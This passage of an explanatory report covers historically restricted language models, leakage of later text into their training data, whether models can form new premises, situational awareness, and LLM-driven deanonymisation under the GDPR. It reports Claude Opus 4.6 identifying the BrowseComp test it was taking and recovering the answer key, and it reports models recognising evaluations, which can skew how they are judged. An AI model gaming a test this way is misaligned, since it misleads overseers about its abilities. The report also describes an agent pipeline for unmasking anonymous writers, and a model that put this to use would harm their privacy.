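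Modern influence can also enter when developers train a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers. After this stage, the smaller version tended to answer in lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule to TypewriterLM, whose example answers could contain only common function words and words from the old passage on which each was based.

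Luo and colleagues then tested several models on 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. These are the shares of events about which each model gave correct information beyond what was in the question:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
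| GPT-1900, conversational version | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The reassuring figures in the right-hand column mean little without those in the column beside it. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it also recalled almost nothing about the events it was supposed to know. Even talkie missed almost half of the earlier events, so it would presumably miss much of any later material it had read. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. Library records dated these by the year the series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

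The problem was harder for Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, because the collections of classical Chinese books did not record when each book was written. A first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program read the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as the name of the sixth-century Liang dynasty, so it classed his collected works as ancient. When Liu gave the resulting model the reign names of the Qing emperors up to 1840, it continued with the next reign name, from after 1840.

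In a second attempt, Liu had a language model date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, then deleted paragraphs containing later names. A search for the terms used in the cleaning found almost nothing, which confirmed only that the cleaning program had run. A search for other terms found at least four whole books from after 1840 and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

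Liu also tested the new model on histories that scholars compiled after the cutoff. Compared with a modern model, its surprise per character was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Ordinary modern models showed no such rise, so the cleaning had clearly removed a lot of later history. But none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late material found by searching the books. The four late books made up 0.05% of the text. The same proportion of talkie's training data would be 130 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books.

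Even a small chance that later text has leaked into the training data can make a successful result hard to interpret. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a small model's training text contains no account of relativity. The model would reproduce the theory half the time if an account had leaked, and would work it out 1% of the time if none had. The chance of seeing the theory is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059, and leakage accounts for 0.05 of that. If the model produces relativity, there is therefore about an 85% chance that its training text contained an account of the theory.

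### Hiding the names instead

Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable substitute for training one only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using models trained on old text to study human behaviour, notes that later knowledge still affects the answers, especially when it is only causally connected to the question. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, cites research in which models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary.

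Another approach is to disguise the episode so that the model cannot recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind with an open-weight model of 20 billion parameters. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did when he dispensed with the ether. Guessing would score 50%. One version of the prompt used the real names. A second replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and a third also removed the statistics.

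| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling rather than judging in these episodes. Relativity was still recognisable when disguised because its formula contains the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which can be identified whatever the letters stand for.

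Recall probably doesn't fully explain the drop. The model could not have read the history of the two invented episodes, but its score on them fell further than on any of the real ones. Meaningful names may also help a model reason. On the three real episodes alone, accuracy fell from 89% to 64%, a smaller drop than the overall one, and each real episode had only 12 trials per condition.

Disguising an episode would probably work less well on stronger models, because they could recognise it from less evidence. A successful answer about a disguised episode would then raise the same doubt as before.

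### Whether a language model can form a new premise

A model that cannot recognise an episode needs another way to reach the new theory. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argued that language models do not have one. Zahavy distinguished three kinds of inference: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising observation.

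Zahavy argued that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because there was too little data. Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit. Experiments had also shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion, but this equality was already part of Newton's theory. Deduction could not have supplied the new axioms either, since it starts from axioms. Einstein therefore needed an abductive "jump", which Zahavy attributed to thought experiments rooted in physical sensation. Zahavy held that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the jump, and proposed connecting them to world models, which simulate physical scenes consistently.

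The argument about Einstein is more convincing than the conclusion about language models. A language model can write down any premise that words or symbols can express, so the hard part must be picking a good one from a huge number of bad ones. Zahavy would presumably answer that a system with no feel for physics has nothing to guide the choice. But text contains plenty of guidance, including other people's thought experiments, and there is no obvious reason a model couldn't use it.

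Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, agreed that discovery often depends on abduction, but treated it as a matter of probability. They placed discoveries on a "frontier" of statements that the training data make plausible without settling. A model gives some probability to frontier statements, both true and false. If γ is the average chance that a frontier statement the model produces is true, then:

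probability given to discoveries / probability given to frontier falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.2, the model produces four falsehoods for every discovery. Someone then has to test its claims to find the true ones, and a model that can run the tests itself will make more progress than one that can't.

The theory also predicts that a model can discover more if a larger share of the facts in its training data appear only once. A large share of such facts suggests that many others remain unseen, and a well-calibrated model assigns those unseen facts some probability. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied this share in training sets about materials and gene regulation. They counted how often models exactly recovered chemical formulas and DNA changes from test sets that postdated the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models recovered more of them when the share was larger, in two model families and at different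 reasoning budgets. The models could therefore reach some later results, though these fit within existing science and did not require new axioms.

Zhang came closer to testing the jump. Models read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events in a world with different physics. They then stated the world's rules, made them precise and used them to predict new events. In one world, force was proportional to velocity rather than acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's physics, and a third, Decay World, had invented laws in four areas. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds, but none in Decay World. There they almost always predicted the right direction of change, but often calculated its size using real-world physics.

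Models that were structurally unable to form even simple unfamiliar premises would be unlikely to pass 6 of 15 runs. Zahavy could reply that finding a rule behind a dozen observations is induction, and that these models had been trained on text about Aristotle. The failures in Decay World look more like interference from stored knowledge than a lack of imagination. All three models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

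New premises can also begin without a physical picture. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined eight episodes in which physicists introduced concepts that became part of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. At least four of them began with a theorem or a demand for consistency rather than an experiment. For instance, physicists proposed the charm quark so that certain reactions absent from experiments would cancel out in the theory. A system good at deduction might reach such a premise by finding a contradiction and working out what would remove it. The paper adds that its authors knew of no discovery system with a formal theory in which to prove such theorems.

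The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle the dispute, because they start from accepted axioms and Zahavy had already granted that models could handle deduction. There is better evidence for his side in physics. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sorted discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. They found AI examples of the first two, but none of the third as of July 2026. That absence is far from proof that a language model cannot make a discovery of the third kind.

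If Zahavy is right, developers may be able to supply the missing ability with a tool. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes letting a language model call a simulator at a few points in its reasoning, much as models now call a search engine or run code.

Inferring facts about people also rarely requires a jump as large as Einstein's. The mathematics model used a very ordinary kind of abduction when it explained a pattern of timestamps by supposing that something worked in shifts.

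### From small models to large ones

All the models trained only on old text are small by current standards, and none has had the long training in reasoning that leading models receive. If one of them can do a task, a larger model trained on the same text should normally be able to do it too. Talkie's decoding function, for example, is evidence that a larger model with the same cutoff could write at least that much Python. A failure is much weaker evidence about larger models, because the small model may lack more basic skills. If GPT-1900 cannot derive relativity, the reason may be that it cannot reliably answer school science questions.

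Models of different sizes would show more than any single model. The slow improvement in talkie's Python scores suggests that the ability grows with scale, but the solutions so far are all so simple that it would be risky to assume the trend extends to relativity.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still counted talkie among the largest models of its kind. The other recent releases have extended the method to new languages rather than larger sizes. Lüshi-1840 has 983 million parameters, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduced models trained on Polish text from before 1918, drawn from a collection of 3.1 billion words.

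The supply of old text also limits how large these models can usefully become. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Developers might make such a model more capable by training it to reason on mathematics problems that a computer generates and checks, which would add few facts about the world. They could also use a later cutoff, such as 2020, to train on far more text, but fewer major discoveries have happened since then, and the training text would already contain many of the ideas behind those discoveries.

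Similarly, if a developer trains a small domain-restricted model as a trial and finds that it cannot infer anything about people, that result does not show that a larger model trained on the same filtered text couldn't either. The larger model might learn patterns that the small one missed.

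## An agent that worked out which test it was taking

Some facts about a model's situation, such as today's date or whether the person asking a question is a customer or a tester, cannot be in its training text because they become true only after training ends. The developer has no need to filter these facts out. The model either is told them or works them out from the information available to it. Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had worked out which test it was taking.

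### From failed searches to the name of the test

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that measures how well AI agents can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two ways the company ran the benchmark. In one, a single agent could search the web, open pages and run code. In the other, a coordinating agent had no such tools but could create subagents that did. On two questions in the multi-agent version, the model inferred that it was taking a test and identified the test as BrowseComp.

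The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes a run in which the model started with ordinary searches on dozens of sites and in twelve languages, processing about 30 million tokens. After hundreds of searches had failed, it examined the question itself, which was so specific that it looked contrived, like an exam or AI benchmark question. The model also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat. The question did come from a test, but it had an answer.

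The model then worked through the benchmarks it knew about. It suspected GAIA, another test for AI agents, but ruled it out after checking 122 of its questions. It then sent subagents to look for other candidates, and they found BrowseComp. The model went on to recover the benchmark's answer key. In one of the two successful runs, it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it. In the other, it submitted the answer directly.

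The agent's suspicion was ordinary abduction, like the mathematics model's inference from timestamps. Suppose that one in 20 of the questions an agent receives comes from a test, that wording this contrived is 20 times as common in tests as in real requests, and that searches fail this badly three times as often on test questions. The wording alone would move the odds of a test from 1 to 19 to about even, and the failed searches would then raise them to about 3 to 1. Those odds would make checking worthwhile but still leave room for doubt, and finding the same question in a published benchmark would remove almost all of it.

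The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons. In four cases it turned entirely to searching for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic did not regard any of this as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search.

### What the model already knew

Claude's weights must have stored the existence of AI benchmarks, GAIA's name, and some idea of what benchmark questions look like. They may also have stored something about BrowseComp, which came out in April 2025, since Claude's public web training data ran to May of that year. They could not have stored the fact that this particular conversation, months later, was part of a test.

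*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, warns that a model may recognise a public benchmark only because it has memorised it. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this case, because a model that remembered the question would have had little reason to use 30 million tokens searching, or to start with the wrong benchmark.

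The case also bears on Byrnes's argument that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view. Claude could connect the two by comparing the question it was answering with questions that other people had published. Any assistant gets this kind of connection from the requests it receives. The case suggests that Byrnes's argument would not cover a model that people use as an assistant, though it doesn't refute him, because he had in mind a system with no representation of itself.

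*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats better logical reasoning as a route to situational awareness, which it divides into five levels. These range from identifying oneself as an AI, through telling a test from ordinary use, to predicting one's own behaviour. In March 2026 the paper rated leading models as reliable at identifying themselves but only starting to tell tests from ordinary use. In these two runs, Claude recognised that it was being tested and also named the test.

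### What a smaller budget would have hidden

One run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026). This was probably the run that used 30 million tokens on ordinary searches. If so, the model used about three quarters of the run's tokens before changing its approach.

A tester who allowed only the median budget would have stopped that run less than 4% of the way through its ordinary searches. The transcript would have shown an agent looking things up, and the tester would probably have concluded that the model could not work out which test it was taking. Repeating the run at the same budget would not have helped much, because a limit set at the median cuts short the questions that take longest, and in this case the suspicion arose only after a very long series of failures.

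How a developer counts tokens also matters. Anthropic capped the single agent at 10 million tokens, about a quarter of what this run used. In the multi-agent version, it capped the coordinating agent at one million, but that agent could keep creating subagents, each with room for 200,000 tokens at a time. A stated budget of one million tokens could therefore be badly misleading unless it includes every agent's tokens. The description of the toolset can also mislead. Anthropic reported its BrowseComp scores with the model's separate thinking mode off, but the model still wrote out its reasoning as it worked.

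Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version (0.87% of the questions) and three in the single-agent version (0.24%). Two of the 11 involved identifying the benchmark. The other nine presumably came from answers that had leaked onto the web, because Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran all 11 questions again. The model still answered eight of them correctly. If the two versions were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but could be luck. The figures also don't separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of using more tokens.

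Claude identified the benchmark even more rarely, on two of 1,266 questions (0.16%). If a developer had set ε at 1%, the claim that Claude could not identify BrowseComp would have held on average, even at the full budget. But that average includes many questions that Claude answered quickly and had no reason to wonder about. The probability may have been much higher on the two hardest cases, but one run of each is not enough to tell. Such rare successes are also easy to miss. A tester who read 100 runs chosen at random would have about an 85% chance of seeing neither, and would need about 1,900 runs at this rate for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

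Blocking websites limits what an agent can look up, but it is hard to do completely. For another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites and had a second model review every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answers online. An improved check later found three cases the original had missed.

### Noticing a test without naming it

A model needs far less computation to notice that it is in some kind of test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, to describe its current situation. It correctly answered that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, although this was not stated in the prompt. The request was a strong clue, since few customers ask a chatbot to describe its situation.

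*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists several less obvious clues that earlier research had identified, including terms used mainly in evaluations, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal exchanges. Needham and colleagues found that models could tell tests from real use at rates well above chance, and *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) notes that they could still do so after the researchers removed explicit markers. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 out of 1 on tasks for agents.

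Newer models seem to use this knowledge more often. Anthropic's audits put a model through simulated situations while a second system examines its internal activity. A judge then scores how much awareness of being tested shaped something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reported that 43% of transcripts passed the threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complained that the wording leaves the true rate unclear and that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% also doesn't establish that the model knew it was being tested, because all of these situations were tests and a model that suspected a test everywhere would score highly too.

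### What day it is

The date is a simpler fact about a model's situation, and some models have got it wrong even when they had good evidence. People usually start using a model months after its knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out in February 2026, nine months after its web data ended.

Language models can infer the current year from the verb tenses in their training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measured how likely they were to continue with a past-tense verb rather than a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implicit current year. Across 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, this year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years,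 compared with 2.71 for an older method. So even if a developer deleted every statement of the current date from the training text, a model could still estimate the date well from the verbs.

The researchers also asked two of the 13 models for the year directly. The models' answers were erratic, and became consistent only after training on example conversations, which usually contain recent dates. But when the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the smaller model still consistently answered 2021, only two years earlier than the answer from a version trained with those examples.

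Telling a model the date affects the year it states more than the verb tenses it uses. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year between 1900 and 2250 in the instructions of a small model they had trained to accept one. The model stated the right year for 94.6% of the targets, but its verb tenses matched the target for only 1.7%. For a larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, the figures were 100% and 53.3%. Whether a model appears to know the year therefore depends partly on which of these a tester measures.

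A model could use reasoning to make a better guess at the current date than its training cutoff. If it knows that developers usually release models some months after the training data ends, and that people go on using them for a year or more, it should guess a date well after its cutoff. It would need a clock, a document or a search to find the exact day, because it can't deduce that from its training text.

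In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) recounts that the model, whose training data ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results. It accused him of trying to trick it and pointed out supposed signs that the material was AI-generated. He then realised he had forgotten to switch on its search tool. Once the tool was on, the model read the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

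The screenshots had already given the model the date, so the search tool probably helped mainly by providing a source that Karpathy did not control. Faking the results of searches that the model chooses is much harder than faking a few screenshots. The model's suspicion had some basis, since people do try to trick chatbots and it had no memory of anything after 2024.

Search does not always settle the matter. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 with search switched on and the date, 12 February 2026, in its prompt. The model concluded that real news stories were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. It was partly right, since the writer was trying it out for the post. It nearly always gave a sensible answer in the end, so a test of its answers alone would have missed the confusion.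 One commenter wondered whether this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

Users have reported similar trouble with files and coding tools. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed dates from 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, Gemini supplied nonexistent web links when working inside a coding tool, while the ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current links. These are anecdotes about one family of models, and a developer could probably train the habit away. Still, a model that has the evidence but rejects it may look exactly like one that lacks the evidence, until someone changes its instructions or tools.

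### A model that had never read about AI

If a developer removed all text about AI from the training data, the model would have no concept of an AI benchmark and no list of benchmarks to check. It would presumably still know about exams, quizzes and treasure hunts, so it could notice that a question seemed contrived and suspect that someone had set it as a puzzle. With web search, it could then look up where such puzzles come from and read about AI benchmarks. It would probably still be able to identify BrowseComp, but in more steps.

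Without search, such a model might not work out that it is a machine. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examined a model that described itself in three incompatible ways depending on how the request was framed. Answering as an assistant, it called itself an AI language model without human consciousness, but in response to one diary prompt it described a human's day. The paper attributes this to the model reproducing whatever kind of text fits the request. A model trained only on writing by and about people would therefore write as a person by default. That default would show what the model had read, but not what it could infer given some evidence and a reason to think about what it is.

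A model's files and clock could give it clues about what it is. Suppose the model can read a log showing that it received a request at 14:02:10 and finished a 1,500-word reply at 14:02:40. That is 50 words a second, while a fast typist manages fewer than two. The model could conclude that no person typed the reply, although it might think of a recording or a prepared text before it thought of a language model. A developer could remove this clue by leaving the times out of the log.

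The instructions and tools are harder to clean. In the BrowseComp runs with a single agent, Anthropic told the model how many tokens it could use, which would be strange to tell a human researcher. Code often runs on a separate machine from the model, which limits what running it would reveal about the model's hardware. But that machine may hold software whose documentation discusses AI, and the model could read it.

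Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model trained without text about AI can work out what it is. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filtered model, but their prompts told it that it was an AI, and they later trained it on 2.15 million example conversations. Levine and colleagues report no such test for talkie.

A tester could start with an item from the Situational Awareness Dataset, from 2024, that asks the model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that had never read about AI would not understand the question, so the tester would have to ask instead whether a person or a machine was writing the reply. The tester could give the log to some copies of the model and not to others, and see whether the copies with the log replied in German more often. But the question would itself suggest that a machine might be able to write,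 which may be the idea the model was missing. A more informative test would be to give the model the log, ask it to explain the times, and see whether it mentions a machine unprompted.

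## Identifying the authors of anonymous text, and the legal test for anonymity

An agent that can trace a question to the benchmark it came from may also be able to trace a piece of writing to its author. Many people post online under invented names, and usually no document states who they are, so a model has to infer their identity from what they wrote and what it can find elsewhere. European data protection law has long needed a rule for when a text counts as anonymous, and that rule depends on the means of identification available, as an indexed absence claim does.

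### From ratings to attributes to names

Picking one person out of 340 million, roughly the population of the United States, takes about 28 bits of information. A birth date supplies up to 15 bits, since 80 years contain about 29,000 days. One of about 40,000 postal codes supplies up to another 15, and gender supplies one more. The real total is lower because some postal codes have many more people than others, but it is often enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that these three facts single out 87% of Americans. It also cites the best-known attack of this kind, in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb in 2008.

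That attack needed a table of films, ratings and dates. Forum posts are prose, so a person had to read them first, and few targets were worth the trouble. Language models removed the need for a human reader. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well models infer personal attributes, such as a writer's location, occupation or income, from text supplied at inference time. Until then, privacy researchers had worried mostly about models repeating details memorised in training. Staab and colleagues found that models could infer such attributes on a scale nobody had managed before, and that neither anonymising the text nor training the models to behave well prevented it.

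Knowing that a writer is a nurse in Leeds still leaves thousands of candidates. A 2025 system called AutoProfiler extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy, but its developers searched LinkedIn by hand to test whether those attributes led to a name. Later models can also do that search. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab and colleagues that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is that identifying someone costs less.

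### Agents on the open web

In their first experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent with web search a description of a person and asked it for the name. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the descriptions. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

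The agent did less well on Reddit. It named 13 of 25 academics, and 9 of 36 people who had asked strangers to review their CVs. The CV group had mostly discussed software engineering in general terms, which gave the agent few identifying details.

None of these people had tried very hard to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. Another experiment used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had meant to be anonymous and had released after removing some identifying details. The agent worked on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, and it named 11 people. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names correct but could not confirm them. An earlier attack on the same set of interviews had identified 6 of 24, which is almost the same rate. In the other 22 cases the agent either could not decide or refused, and a refusal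 does not show that it could not have found the name.

### Recall at a fixed precision

It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success on the open web is due to the search engine, so Lermen and colleagues built a second procedure that matches people against a fixed list of accounts. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, a similarity search produces a shortlist, and stronger models pick the best match and rate their confidence in it. If that confidence is below a chosen threshold, the procedure makes no guess. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and recall is the share of people on the list whom the procedure correctly identifies. A higher threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

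One test looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The true matches again came from users who had posted the link themselves.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
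| Search, then high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison with the older method is a little unfair, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for ratings and this test used a list of 332 attributes such as employers and cities. Lermen and colleagues ran a test closer to its original purpose on 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts and gave both methods the same titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the older method matched none of the users and the language models matched 2.8%. That is low, but the two halves of each person's posts had only 2.5 films in common on average. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

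For a third test, they split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and mixed the later halves with those of 5,000 other people. The full procedure matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

More reasoning helped most when the models had to be nearly certain of a match. On Hacker News, it made no real difference at 90% precision but raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99%. On the film forums, it raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. A tester who allowed only low reasoning effort would therefore have missed half the film fans the model could match at 99% precision.

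Lermen and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models were reasoning and not just remembering. But *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning also helps models recall facts encoded in their weights, which weakens the argument. The answers were on public Hacker News profiles, and Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training text includes Hacker News and Reddit, though not LinkedIn. A test on accounts opened after the models' knowledge cutoffs would be more convincing.

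### Larger crowds and missing people

The task gets harder slowly as the list of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the full procedure found about 68% of people among 1,000 Hacker News users and about 55% among 89,000. Similarity search alone fell from 48% to 27%. Every tenfold increase in the list adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the information needed, and it reduced the share of people the full procedure found by about 9 percentage points. If that trend continued, the procedure would find 45% of people among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, but nobody has tested it on lists that long.

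In all these tests the right person was on the list. Someone trying to identify a stranger usually can't count on that. Let π be the share of searches for which a match exists. Let t be the share of those searches that end in the right match, w the share that end in a wrong one, and f the share of hopeless searches that still produce a name. Then:

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose t is 50%, and w and f are both 2%. If everyone has a match, precision is 0.50 / 0.52, or 96%. If only one search in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0002 + 0.0198) = 20%, so four names in five are wrong, even though t, w and f are unchanged.

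An attacker can compensate by guessing less often. Lermen and colleagues estimated from the divided Reddit histories that, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, a version of their procedure could find about 9% of the people who could be found while keeping 90% precision. They concede that their recall figures are probably too high for ordinary accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply to those accounts too. That seems plausible if the attacker chooses the threshold using a realistic π.

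Careful editing may also protect people better than these figures suggest. Lermen and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which the best models identified people well from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for an agent that can search for hours.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, sets out how to tell the two apart. The test, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by another person. The factors include the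 cost and time needed for identification and the technology available when the controller processes the data. IAPP's *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable* explains that a person does not count as identifiable merely because someone with unlimited time and resources might in theory identify them.

These are nearly the same terms as in an indexed absence claim. Cost and time correspond to the budget B, and the toolset T corresponds to the available technology and any other data the holder can reach. But the law sets no number for ε. According to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU, the Court of Justice does not count a means as reasonably likely to be used if the real risk of identification is insignificant. It is unclear whether 2.8%, or about 274 of 9,781 film fans, would be insignificant.

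The risk of identification can be insignificant because identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or because the law prohibits identification. A legal ban can therefore make data anonymous even when identifying someone would be easy. A claim that a model lacks certain knowledge is different, because forbidding a model to infer something does not remove its ability to do so.

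The Irish regulator asked the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators, when an AI model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) answered that models trained on personal data do not always qualify, so regulators must decide case by case. GRIP's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* summarises the two conditions. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model, and very unlikely that anyone could extract their data by querying it. Regulators judge both by the means reasonably likely to be used. For extraction, these presumably include letting the model reason at length before it answers.

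Both conditions concern people in the training data. A model trained with placeholders instead of names, like those of Cohen and colleagues, might come close to meeting them. But those models were good at using documents they were given, so a larger one with web search could presumably still help identify who wrote a forum post. A model can therefore be anonymous in the EDPB's sense and still identify people it never read about in training. Anyone who used it this way would be handling personal data, so the GDPR would apply to them.

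### The same comments in different hands

The phrase "another person" in Recital 26 left room for disagreement. If one organisation can identify who wrote a comment, the comment might be personal data for everyone who holds a copy, or only for those who can identify the writer themselves.

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español failed in 2017. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The SRB collected their comments, replaced their names with random codes and passed the comments to an outside firm. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest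 CJEU judgement* notes that only the SRB could link the codes back to people. Such data are called pseudonymised.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the SRB should have told the authors who it would send their comments to. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside.

According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. A comment can therefore be about its author without mentioning the author's life, which leaves the question of whether the holder can identify the author. On that question, the Court took what *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a law journal note, calls the "relative" approach. Pseudonymised comments may be personal data for the organisation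 with the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. The Court assessed that duty from the SRB's point of view at the time it collected the comments, when the SRB knew who had written them. An organisation therefore can't avoid telling people where their data will go just because the recipient won't know who they are.

The European Commission tried to write a test of this kind into the definition of personal data. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have excluded pseudonymised data for any organisation without the means to re-identify the person, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion that a definition should state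 what personal data is rather than what it is not, as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

Governments disagreed about the new definition. When a Council draft dropped it in February 2026, the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven member states, protested that this would undermine the simplification companies had been promised. In August, Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the rules when an organisation can't identify the person it's about, while Portugal wanted no change (Tar, 2026, *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus*).

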